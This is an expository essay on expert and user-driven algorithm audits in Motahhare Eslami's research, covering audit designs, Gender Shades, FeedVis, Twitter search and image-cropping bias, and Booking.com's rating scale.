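# User-driven and expert algorithm audits in the work of Motahhare Eslami

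## How expert audits work: the 2014 designs and Gender Shades

Motahhare Eslami is a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who studies, mostly with co-authors, how ordinary users find and test harmful behaviour in algorithms. An algorithm audit is a test of whether an algorithmic system behaves in a harmful or discriminatory way, usually done from outside by examining the system's outputs. In an expert audit, researchers, journalists, officials or company staff design and direct the test. In a user-driven audit, users decide how the test proceeds. Eslami's work raises the questions of how the two compare in method and in what they can show, and how far people can combine them.

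Much of the vocabulary for both user-driven and expert audits comes from expert auditing. A good deal of it goes back to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 conference paper by Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues. Three of its four authors have also worked with Eslami.

### The audit study

The word "audit" here comes from the audit study, which economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Social scientists later applied the method to hiring. In the best-known version, a researcher writes two résumés with equal education and experience, puts a name such as Emily on one and Lakisha on the other, and sends them to real employers. The researcher tosses a coin to decide which employer gets which name, then counts the replies to each name.

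The coin toss lets the experiment show cause. Employers differ in many ways, such as how picky they are or how badly they need staff, but chance spreads these differences over both groups, so with enough employers the groups differ, on average, only in the name they saw. If Emily gets more replies than chance would explain, the name made the difference. The researcher needs no access to anyone's hiring rules or private thoughts. Counting how many Black and white applicants a firm has hired can't isolate the cause, because those applicants may also differ in schooling, experience or the jobs they applied for, and any of these could produce the gap.

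Some audit studies send people rather than written applications, for instance to ask for a mortgage or buy a car. Their results are harder to interpret because two testers never differ in only one trait, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it.

These audits burden the people being tested, who never consent and who waste time on applicants who do not exist. Sandvig and colleagues argue that only very important questions justify this. As a warning, they cite a Columbia business professor who sent New York restaurants false complaints of food poisoning in 2001 to study customer service, after which the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

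Moving the method to internet platforms changes its target. A housing auditor tests many landlords to estimate how common discrimination is, rather than to investigate any one of them. But a single search engine may hold up to 98% of a national market, so an audit of search is in practice an audit of one company. This makes it more like investigative reporting, and the company is likely to resist.

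The 2014 paper also argues for collecting many observations, because individual trial and error catches some harms but others appear only as a statistical pattern. In 2012, some YouTube uploaders drew traffic by marking videos with cleavage in the thumbnail as "responses" to popular topical clips. A viewer who gets one such recommendation after a news item learns almost nothing from it, because it could have appeared for many reasons. If it happens to viewers of political news generally, the platform is steering them from politics toward these videos. The paper acknowledges that nobody had measured whether this was happening.

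### The five designs of 2014

In a code audit, the researcher obtains the algorithm and reads it to learn which rules the engineers wrote, sending nothing to the platform. The precedent comes from air travel. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used, and arranged its search results to favour American's flights. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required the operators of such systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to order flights and how they weighted each one.

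Sandvig and colleagues doubted that examining an algorithm's code would reveal much. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers. Even Reddit, which had opened its code, kept back the part that protects its voting from bots. A trusted third party could hold the code in escrow, but that would not solve the deeper problem that no program contains a line instructing it to discriminate illegally. An algorithm's behaviour depends on both its code and the personal data it processes, so it may do harm with one dataset and none with another. Expert programmers publicly disagreed about what the open part of Reddit's ranking code did, and those investigating it ended up running data through it and observing the results.

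In a noninvasive user audit, researchers don't examine a platform's code. They survey users about what the platform showed them, or users agree to share their searches and results. The platform has little to object to because it sees only ordinary use. But researchers don't assign anything at random, so if poorer users report worse search results, the algorithm may have treated them worse, or they may have searched for different things. The sample must also include enough people from every group that might fare differently, and people are reluctant to discuss income, race or health. Memory is also unreliable. Other survey research comparing reported with measured behaviour has found error rates as high as 50%. Researchers could avoid relying on memory by collecting screenshots, saved pages or data from browser plug-ins, and the 2014 paper suggests that this version might work on a large scale.

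In a scraping audit, the researcher runs a script that sends repeated queries directly to the platform, often faster than any person could, and stores the results. A journalist at *The Atlantic* did this to Netflix by stepping through its web addresses, and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. Scraping is a good way to take an inventory of public information but a poor way to establish causes, since the researcher neither randomises nor manipulates anything. A researcher could not tell from a list of genres, for example, whether Netflix would treat a man and a woman differently.

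The four authors also worried that scraping might be illegal. Platforms' terms of service often forbid automated downloading, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. If the site's owner defines what counts as authorised, breaking the terms might be criminal. One author had received legal advice that such scraping was almost certainly illegal.

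The audit design most similar to the résumé experiment is the sock-puppet audit, in which programs pose as users with chosen traits. The researcher can assign the traits at random, have the accounts behave alike in every other respect, and record what the platform shows each of them. Two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned an audit of this kind, which the US District Court for the District of Columbia described in its opinion in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). They meant to create fictitious job seekers on hiring websites, post fictitious jobs, and compare how the sites ranked the candidates, to see whether race, gender or age made a difference. Every fake profile and advertisement would be labeled as fake.

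Because the researchers control the fake accounts' traits, they can attribute differences in treatment to those traits. They can also study matters such as HIV status without asking any real person to disclose it. But too many fake accounts may change the behaviour of a system that learns from its users, while too few may leave a real bias undetected. Sandvig and colleagues considered the right number an open research question, though they expected the fake accounts to have little effect on the biggest platforms. They were more concerned about the legal risk.

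A crowdsourced audit uses people instead of programs. Researchers recruit testers through a marketplace for small online jobs, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, give them tasks to do on the platform being audited, and collect what they see. For example, researchers might pay people around the world a small amount to run the same searches and send in the results, which varies location without deceiving anyone.

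"Auditing Algorithms" considers the crowdsourced audit the most promising of its five designs. A crowd can run far more tests than a few research assistants, and a real person using a real account is unlikely to break rules against bots or violate the CFAA. The paper finds it absurd that a program acting like a user might be illegal when hiring a person to act like a program is not, but this difference favours the crowdsourced design.

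So they preferred the crowdsourced design largely because of how they read the law, and less because of what it can prove. It can be weaker than a sock puppet audit at showing what causes a difference in results. Testers in Lagos and Oslo differ in their search histories as well as their location, and unless the researchers control for search history, either could explain the difference. Testers also have to be paid. Volunteers could replace them, in what the paper calls a collaborative audit, and could explore sensitive topics by assuming other identities, but this would bring back the problem of false data.

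BiddingForTravel, a website for customers of Priceline and similar services where travellers named their own price for a hotel room, was already close to a collaborative audit. Just after bidding, members used an online form to report what they had offered and whether the bid had succeeded. Others analysed the pooled reports and advised the next bidder. This led to an allegation that the "average bid" Priceline displayed to guide its customers was probably false.

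A customer with one rejected bid could hardly have reached that conclusion. The evidence was still loose because members selected themselves and bid on whatever trips they happened to be taking, and Sandvig and colleagues thought a slightly more systematic approach would make such findings sounder. But the members were pursuing their own question with data they had between them, and no researcher had recruited them or set them a task.

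### Gender Shades as a benchmark audit

None of the five designs requires the auditor to know the correct output, and for a news feed there may not be one. When a system's task does have a right answer, auditors can run a benchmark audit, in which they test the system on a labelled dataset and compare error rates between groups. In a well-known example, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested commercial software that classifies a photographed face as male or female.

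Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the subjects in IJB-A and 86.2% in Adience, two existing test sets, so Buolamwini and Gebru first built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high share of women in parliament and for the range of skin colour between them.

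Gender Shades labelled skin type instead of race, because racial categories vary between countries and cover many shades. Three annotators, including the authors, used dermatologists' six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and a surgical dermatologist provided the definitive labels. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. This coarse division reduces the effect of one-point labelling errors. The annotators judged gender from names, titles and appearance. They used binary labels because the products did, and the paper acknowledges that this leaves out transgender people.

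In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. These are the percentages of faces that each product misclassified:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
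| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The overall error rates in the last column obscure the differences between groups. Each is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the test set. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%. IBM's overall rate is therefore 7.39 + 3.00 + 1.65 + 0.09, or about 12.1%. In IJB-A the corresponding shares were 4.4%, 16.0%, 20.2% and 59.4%. With the same group rates, IBM's overall error rate on that mix would be only about 5%. A company could report that figure honestly while selling software that misclassified one in three darker-skinned women.

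The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting and included both lighter and darker subjects. The gap remained. All of Microsoft's errors in this set were on darker-skinned women, 23.8% of whom it misclassified. Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that image quality did not fully account for the gap. They were cautious about the cause, since skin tone may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data. The audit shows that the products failed darker-skinned women far more often, but it can't isolate the reason because researchers can't randomly assign skin types to faces.

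In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Overall error had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points, and error on darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 points. The gap between Microsoft's best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to about 1.5, though IBM's was still nearly 17. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women.

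Raji and Buolamwini credit the improvement to the public naming of rival companies. The comparison supports this explanation but does not prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown, and the named companies may have tuned their products to portraits of this kind. The figures also depend on how errors are counted. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 16.97% for IBM's software on darker-skinned women. IBM reported 3.46% on its own replica of the test, counting only the cases in which its software was more than 99% confident.

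Gender Shades works most like a scraping audit, since the researchers sent many queries directly to a system and recorded the answers. Raji and Buolamwini compare it to a sock-puppet audit, because the auditors acted as a software developer would who builds on the product and may pass its bias on to others. However, the auditors did not give a puppet a race or gender, since those traits belonged to the faces in the photographs. The companies also offered this access to developers, so submitting photographs was ordinary use of the product. Gender Shades had an answer key, which the 2014 designs lack, and could therefore calculate error rates. But an answer key requires experts to fix the categories beforehand, so this audit would miss a failure that does not line up with skin type or binary gender.

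### Where outside auditors stand now

The fear of prosecution that recurs throughout the 2014 paper has eased. Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, who co-wrote it, joined Wilson, Mislove and a journalism organisation in 2016 in a constitutional challenge to the CFAA. By March 2020 only Wilson and Mislove's free-speech claim remained. The US District Court for the District of Columbia did not have to decide that claim, because it held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. To access a computer "without authorization", a user has to get past a barrier such as a password check. The planned research was therefore lawful under the act, and the court dismissed the case as moot, but noted that a breach of terms may still have civil consequences under other laws.

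A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court also read the CFAA narrowly. A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database for money, and the majority asked only whether he was entitled to access it. His login gave him that access, so his motive did not make the search a crime under the act. The ACLU, in its *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing*, takes this to mean that violating terms of service is not enough for liability. A footnote in the ruling left open whether a contract could ever make access unauthorized, although the digital-rights group EFF doubts that clever drafting of terms would easily do so. For American auditors, scraping public pages and running sock puppets now carry much less criminal risk than they seemed to in 2014, so the legal argument for hiring crowds is weaker.

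The European Union goes further in Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a right to request public data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Vetted researchers can also apply for non-public data to study "systemic risks" such as discrimination or harm to elections. The services covered have included ChatGPT since August 2026, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*.

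In practice the second route is slow. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, reports from a conference keynote that regulators had approved no applications for non-public data by mid-September 2026. Applicants must work at academic institutions, have no commercial interests, and apply separately for each platform, so a group like BiddingForTravel's members could not apply. Access to public data has also been uneven. According to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026), the European Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency and researcher-access duties in July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out.

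Outside testing is also still needed when a company shares its data. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) describe a collaboration between Meta and some two dozen academics. A later independent analysis found that the resulting research had made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because it did not disclose temporary changes to the algorithm during the study. Researchers still examine platforms independently. Pierri and colleagues cite a recent investigation of possible bias in X's feed algorithm before the German federal election.

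## Expert methods in Eslami's early studies

Eslami trained with people who proposed the five audit designs in 2014. Karrie Karahalios supervised Eslami's doctorate at the University of Illinois, and Kevin Hamilton and Christian Sandvig sat on the committee for the dissertation, *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (2019), which is listed under Eslami's full surname, Eslamimehdiabadi. All three also published with Eslami in those years. Their joint papers examine platforms from outside, as expert audits do, but several also cover what ordinary users had worked out about the same system.

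### FeedVis: the news feed with and without its filter

An algorithm selects which posts from friends and followed pages each user sees in Facebook's News Feed. In *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman, Karahalios, Hamilton, Sandvig and colleagues described FeedVis, a program that let people see what the algorithm had left out.

A participant logged in to FeedVis with a real Facebook account. Through Facebook's interface for outside developers, the program first collected the posts in the participant's News Feed, then everything on each friend's page that the participant was allowed to see. It matched the two collections by post identification number to find the posts that had never reached the feed. It displayed all the friends' posts in one column and the shown posts in another, with gaps where posts had been hidden. A second screen sorted friends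 by the share of their posts that appeared in the feed, from "rarely shown" (a tenth or less) to "mostly shown" (nine tenths or more).

"Shown" meant only that a post was in the feed, and a user who stopped scrolling early might still have missed it. The researchers checked by asking participants whether they remembered random posts from the shown column, and with a few exceptions they did. Facebook's limit of 600 queries a minute also restricted FeedVis to a week at most, and less for people with many friends.

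The 40 participants came from in and around Champaign, Illinois. The researchers used quotas to make the group resemble the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. Before showing anyone FeedVis, they asked participants whether a public story that an imaginary friend, Sarah, had shared with all her friends would appear in their News Feed. Twenty-five people, or 62.5%, did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They thought that if they had missed a post, it was because they had scrolled past it or not logged in often enough. A sample like this can't show how common this was among all Facebook users, but all except one of the participants used the site every day.

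Eleven of the 25 also learned from FeedVis that they had misread friends whose posts never appeared. Seven had assumed that these friends didn't post. A few thought a friend had left Facebook, and some believed a friend had chosen not to share things with them. The paper's title comes from a participant who had taken a friend's silence to mean that they weren't close.

This is a problem for any audit that relies on what users report. Noninvasive user audits already have to cope with poor memory, but even with perfect memory, these 25 people would have told a surveyor about their own habits or their friends'. Users cannot report a process they do not know exists, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system is working well.

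Of the other 15 participants, who knew about the filter, 12 had noticed that they saw far more from some friends than from others, and seven had reasoned that Facebook had so much material that something had to be filtering it. All 15 had adjusted at least one News Feed setting. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, since Facebook gives managers figures on how many people each post reaches. Having more friends or more years on the site made no noticeable difference to awareness. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people learn about an algorithm by actively engaging with it, and that exposure to its output is not enough. It is unclear from the study whether engagement or awareness came first, because people who already suspect a filter have a reason to look through the settings.

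FeedVis did not show that the filter was harmful overall. When participants could rearrange the results, they moved an average of 43% of their friends to a different category, but only 17% of the posts. More than half came to appreciate the filter once they saw how much of the hidden material was birthday wishes and other exchanges between friends that had little to do with them. Two to six months later, 25 of the 30 people who answered a follow-up said they now used Facebook differently, for example by choosing more carefully which posts to "like". These changes were self-reported, and the study had no control group.

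### Where a search result gets its slant

FeedVis compared the pool of posts with the selection made from it, one person at a time. *Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) used this kind of comparison to measure bias in political searches on Twitter. Eslami and Karahalios were co-authors.

The measurement starts with a score for each tweet, from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic). The researchers scored the person who posted a tweet rather than its wording, because tweets were too short to judge reliably. They compared the interests of the accounts that person followed with those typical of known Democrats and Republicans. The method identified the party of sitting US senators correctly about 92% of the time. But because the score ignores a tweet's content, a Democrat's joke about Donald Trump counts as a Democratic tweet in the results for "Donald Trump".

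Three quantities follow from the scores. Input bias is the mean score of all the tweets relevant to a query, before the ranking system has put them in order:

Input bias = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Output bias has to give more weight to the top of the list, since people read the first results most and trust them most. For each rank r, one takes the average score of the tweets from the top down to that rank, which is a running average B(r). Output bias is the mean of these running averages:

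Output bias = [B(1) + B(2) + … + B(r)] / r

Ranking bias is output bias minus input bias.

Suppose that a query matches just five tweets, and the search engine ranks them like this:

| Rank | Score of the tweet | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.00 |

The five scores add up to zero, so the input bias is 0. The running averages add up to about 2.92, and dividing by five gives an output bias of about 0.58. The ranking bias is therefore also about 0.58. Because the pool was balanced, the whole slant comes from the order. Reversing the list would give −0.58. The top tweet has about 46% of the weight in this measure and the bottom one 4%.

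For the real study, Kulshrestha and colleagues chose 25 queries, made up of the names of 17 presidential candidates and eight phrases or hashtags about the primary debates. For a week in December 2015 they collected the first 20 results for each query every ten minutes. They did this without logging in, so that Twitter could not tailor the results to an account. For the input they used a separate Twitter feed that supplied the tweets containing each query, more than 8.2 million in all. The table gives the averages over the week for four candidates:

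| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.40 | −0.31 |

The results for Sanders leaned heavily Democratic mainly because the people tweeting about him did. For Bush, the pool of tweets leaned slightly Democratic, but the ranking produced results that leaned Republican.

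A user looking at either list could not have known this. An output bias of 0.58 might come from a balanced pool with the Democrats ranked at the top, as in the invented example, or from a pool that already leaned that far, with no bias added by the ranking. Telling these apart requires the pool, and a reader of the first page saw only 20 tweets out of hundreds of thousands. Twitter showed the unranked tweets in a "live" tab, but nobody could have scored them all by hand. The wording of a query also affected the results. "Republican debate" gave an output bias of 0.53 and "rep debate" 0.31, so two people looking up the same event could have come away with different impressions of Twitter.

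A large ranking bias can arise without Twitter favouring a party. Twitter's ranking of tweets about Bush had a bias of −0.40. When Kulshrestha and colleagues re-sorted the tweets purely by number of retweets, the bias was −0.46, and sorting by favourites gave −0.34. The popular tweets about Bush came mostly from Republicans, even though the people tweeting about him leaned slightly Democratic, so a ranking that places popular tweets higher would produce much of this shift without any political aim. Popularity explained less of the bias for a few other queries, and they could not identify the remaining factors from outside Twitter.

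### Booking.com's missing low scores

In the third study, users noticed the problem before the researchers did. Guests who had a terrible stay and gave the hotel the lowest mark in every category on Booking.com expected an overall score of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site gave it 2.5.

*Major changes to review scoring method on Booking com*, a post on a website for hostel managers, reproduces the company's own explanation of the cause. Guests rated six categories, such as cleanliness and staff, by choosing one of four faces, and the site averaged the six ratings. The saddest face was worth 2.5 points and each happier face added 2.5, so no review could score lower than 2.5.

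Raising the lowest possible score helps bad hotels most. If a scale of 0 to 10 were compressed evenly into the range from 2.5 to 10, a score of x would become 2.5 + 0.75x. A hotel that deserves a 4 would get 5.5, an increase of over a third, while one that deserves a 9 would get 9.25, an increase of under 3%. Real guests may not use the faces so evenly, but as long as the top stays fixed and the bottom moves up, scores near the bottom have the most room to rise. Travellers would then find it harder to tell a bad hotel from a mediocre one.

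In *Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear*, Eslami, Vaccaro, Karahalios and Hamilton (2017) compared the ratings of 803 hotels on three booking sites. One site's ratings were up to 37% higher than the others', mainly for hotels of low to medium quality. The study also drew on reviews by 162 users who had discovered the problem independently. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021), which Eslami co-wrote, identifies the site as Booking.com and adds that the researcher behind the comparison had also stumbled on the bias through everyday use.

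Tourism researchers had already reported the odd scale. Mellinas, Martínez María-Dolores and Bernal García (2015) pointed out in *Booking.com* that it ran from 2.5 to 10 and that academics who used the data had wrongly assumed an ordinary scale. The same authors compared the site with Priceline in *Effects of the Booking.com scoring system* (2016) and found significant distortions, particularly for hotels with low and medium scores. This agrees with the 2017 result, so the users' reasoning was the newer part of Eslami's study.

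A guest who chose the lowest mark in every category and got 2.5 had good evidence, without any help, that this was the minimum score, and anyone could repeat the test. Some guests then tried other combinations of marks to see what score the site would return. They disagreed about the reason for this minimum. Some thought the company was deliberately inflating weaker hotels' scores, others that the algorithm rated every hotel too high, or that it was simply wrong.

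A guest could not tell from a review form, though, how much the scoring had raised a hotel's overall rating, which hotels gained most, or whether rival sites rated the same hotels lower. Answering those questions required comparing ratings for hundreds of hotels across several sites. Guests were not randomly assigned to sites, so the ratings may also differ because different people book through each one. The scoring system is a much likelier explanation, because its known minimum score would raise the lowest ratings most, which matches the pattern found. Neither the guests nor the researchers could show what the company had intended.

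Booking.com later dropped the faces from the overall score. Since August 2019 guests have chosen that score directly, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the category ratings no longer count towards it. According to the Universidad de Lleida's *Las nuevas puntuaciones de Booking perjudican a los hoteles de nivel medio* (2021), researchers expected hotels rated 9 or more to lose only one or two tenths of a point, and those under 6, which the old minimum score had helped most, to lose as much as a whole point.

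Shen and colleagues call the change a likely indirect result of the users' audit, but there is little evidence for this. In its notice to hotels, the company credited their feedback and wrote that hotels had said the 2.5 minimum "didn't make sense". Guests' complaints may have reached the company directly or through the hotels, but the notice mentions neither the complaints nor the academic studies.

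The company changed the formula again in January 2025. Mellinas, Di Nolfo-Aiassa and Martin-Fuentes (2025), in *The weight of a review*, worked out from 74,882 reviews of 100 Spanish hotels that the new formula gives 85% of the weight to the latest twelve months, 10% to the year before and 5% to the year before that. Most hotels' scores moved by less than 0.1 points. Guests would have had little chance of noticing this change while filling in a form, whereas the old minimum appeared as soon as they tried to give a lower score.

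### From expert designs to users' own tests

The Twitter study is close to a scraping audit. FeedVis also collected its data automatically, but through the accounts of people who had agreed to take part, as in a noninvasive user audit. This gave the researchers real friendships and real feeds, which sock puppets could not have supplied. The hotel study compared the same hotels on different sites. None of the three used random assignment, which was the strength of the original résumé experiments. In the Twitter study, Kulshrestha and colleagues partly made up for this by measuring the input as well as the output, and they urged other auditors to do the same.

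In the 2014 designs, people mostly supply data or carry out tasks. FeedVis and the hotel study also investigated people's own explanations, including the mistaken ones. Eslamimehdiabadi's dissertation describes work on a review filter in which telling people more about how the filter had reached a decision helped them understand the decision but did not change whether they agreed with it.

The research into how users reasoned also showed that some were already running tests. A few of the FeedVis participants who knew about the filter had compared their friends' pages with their own feeds and found posts missing, a comparison that FeedVis automated. The Booking.com guests entered different ratings and checked the results, much as an expert tests a system whose code is secret. The site gave them no way to talk to one another, so they used their hotel reviews to publish what they had found.

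## How users audit a system themselves

In 2021 Shen, Eslami and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon introduced the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for what the Booking.com guests had been doing. They defined it as the ways in which users detect, understand or question a system's harmful behaviour through their ordinary use of it. Eslami and Kenneth Holstein were joint senior authors. The team began with a few cases they already knew and searched news sites and social media for others, finishing with 15. They examined four closely: Booking.com, the review site Yelp, and two complaints about how Twitter cropped photographs.

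The cases differ along three dimensions. Expertise is how much the users know about algorithms. Collectiveness is how much they work together, regardless of how many there are. The Booking.com guests, for example, had no way to share their findings with each other. Organicness is how far the users start and steer the audit without outside help. ImageNet Roulette is in the middle on organicness because Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen built the web page, which showed how a model trained on a well-known image collection would label a picture, but visitors chose the pictures and discussed the results among themselves on social media.

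Everyday audits differ from crowdsourced audits in that users, rather than researchers, decide what to ask and what to try next, often by arguing about it in public. Experts can advise the users, as long as the users keep directing the work.

### The cropped photographs

In 2018, Twitter began cropping photographs using a model trained on records of people's eye movements. The model scored each point in a picture by how likely people were to look at it, and the software placed the crop around the highest-scoring point.

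In September 2020 a researcher, Colin Madland, posted a screenshot on Twitter to show that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. The screenshot showed both men side by side, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. This is an example of what Shen and colleagues call initiation, the phase when someone comes across a harmful output, usually by accident. Madland may have noticed the crop more easily because he was already thinking about software that handled dark skin badly.

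The next phase is awareness raising. Madland tweeted about the crop, and eventually thousands of users joined the discussion. Madland had already begun the hypothesising and testing by posting the same picture with the two men's positions swapped. The preview still showed Madland. Another user put Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the US Senate, at one end of a long image and Barack Obama at the other. McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. To test whether the software favoured the red of McConnell's tie over the blue of Obama's, the user swapped the ties, and McConnell appeared again.

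As in the résumé experiment, users changed one thing at a time. Their tests ruled out position and tie colour as causes for one pair of photographs, but couldn't show that skin colour was the cause, because the two faces differed in many other ways. Users then tried different backgrounds, contrast levels and numbers of people, as well as cartoon characters and dogs. An engineering lead at Twitter joined the discussion to explain that the cropping software did not use facial recognition.

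The last phase, remediation, can take the form of press coverage, lawsuits or a change by the company. Users sometimes make repairs themselves, as when some TikTok users deliberately commented on videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour that they believed the app was suppressing. Repairs don't always last. Google announced in 2020 that it had fixed gender stereotypes in its translations, but users found them in other languages the following year.

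Twitter responded to the cropping complaints with *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), a post that promised users more control over their pictures. It also described the test the company had run before releasing the software. Staff had joined two faces from different demographic groups in random order and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 200 times for each of four pairs of groups and found no racial or gender bias.

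### What Twitter measured afterwards

Two hundred trials can only detect a fairly large bias. Even if the software had no preference, chance would often move the result several points away from 50%, so only a figure below about 43% or above 57% would stand out. A true preference of 54% would usually have gone unnoticed.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran a much larger test for the company. They took photographs of celebrities, with race and gender labels based on the public database Wikidata, drew one at random from each of two groups and joined them. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups, which reduced the margin of error to about one percentage point. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the results as differences from an even split, which correspond to these shares:

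| Groups compared | Group the crop favoured | Share of pairs in which it did |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The crop did favor white people over Black people, as users had said, but the bias was much smaller than their most widely shared examples suggested, especially for men. If someone had joined random photographs of a white man and a Black man from this collection, the crop would have chosen the Black man 48% of the time. The McConnell picture was therefore very weak evidence of a general pattern, even after repeated rearrangement. Some users had also posted examples of the crop choosing men over women, but the measurements showed that it favored women.

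Yee and colleagues also looked for causes, which the users had been unable to identify. One possible cause is contrast, because most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining them first, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men. One Twitter user had earlier run 92 trials on a plain white background, and the crop favoured Black faces. This fits the contrast explanation, but 92 trials are too few to establish much, and the researchers call their evidence inconclusive.

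The software was designed to crop every picture around its highest-scoring point, which amplified any difference in scores. Two faces in a picture often have almost the same score, so a tiny advantage decided which one appeared. Everyone who posted the same picture also got the same crop.

The other Twitter complaint was that crops sometimes showed women's bodies instead of their faces. A user raised this in January 2019, after the crops in a news site's tweet cut off the heads of two women but not of two men. Hardly anyone joined in. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of each gender and found that at most three crops per hundred missed the head, usually because they landed on something like the number on a sports jersey. They argue that such a crop can still demean a woman, because people who see it don't know what caused it.

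For this reason they did not think equal percentages would solve the problem. A person who posts a photograph may care a great deal about who is in it, but had no say in how the software cropped it. They recommended replacing the automatic crop, and by May 2021 Twitter was showing standard-sized photographs in full to everyone. Users' examples had already led the company to promise in October 2020 that it would rely less on the software, before anyone had established the pattern and while the company's own tests still showed no bias.

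### Why experts miss harms

Shen and colleagues give several reasons why users may find harms that trained auditors overlook. Auditors may lack the cultural background or experience to recognise a harm. One product team spent months reducing gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software, then learned after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Other harms arise only in a particular social setting, which is hard to reproduce in a test, or when people use a system in ways its makers did not foresee. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations with Twitter users, and within 24 hours it was producing racist and misogynistic messages. Hiring crowd workers to test a system doesn't necessarily help, because they may differ from its real users and they carry out set tasks instead of using the system for their own purposes.

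The cropping case is a poor example of unforeseen use, although Shen and colleagues present it as one. Twitter's staff had anticipated the comparison users later made, between a white face and a Black face in the same picture, and had also randomised the faces' positions. A simpler explanation for why the staff found nothing is that they ran few trials. The users' contribution was to put enough public pressure on the company to make it test again.

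### Asking people to search for harm

People in the 15 cases had mostly come across problems by chance. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022), also co-authored by Eslami, studied what happens when researchers ask users to look for problems. The researchers recruited 23 people, mostly through social media, online job listings and community mailing lists. In an interview of about an hour, each participant thought aloud while searching Google Images for, for example, a librarian, a thug and a wedding. The researchers had picked these searches because they expected biased results. Participants then made up their own searches.

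For the next 14 days, participants kept a diary of potentially harmful behaviour they found online, with screenshots and explanations. Twenty-two of them sent in 160 reports, 74 from their everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. The researchers paid $5 a report for up to six reports, so the total is weak evidence of how much people would report unprompted. In 77 of the reports, participants described something as both harmful and produced by an algorithm. DeVos and colleagues studied how people reasoned and did not try to establish whether each reported bias was real.

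Personal experience strongly influenced where people looked. One participant, who described herself as plus-size, noticed that the results for "group of people" lacked larger bodies. Another, in a lesbian relationship and tired of seeing straight weddings, typed "lesbian wedding" from the start. Some drew on films or what had happened to people close to them. Many also noticed things the researchers had not planned for, such as that the wedding pictures showed no disabled people.

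Participants' experience could also mislead them. Some expected a bias, found little or no evidence of it, and still concluded that they had been right. Participants also had no agreed standard for judging the results. A single picture of someone from a minority sometimes convinced people that the results were diverse, and sometimes that they were biased. After searching for pictures of a beautiful woman, one participant thought every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone.

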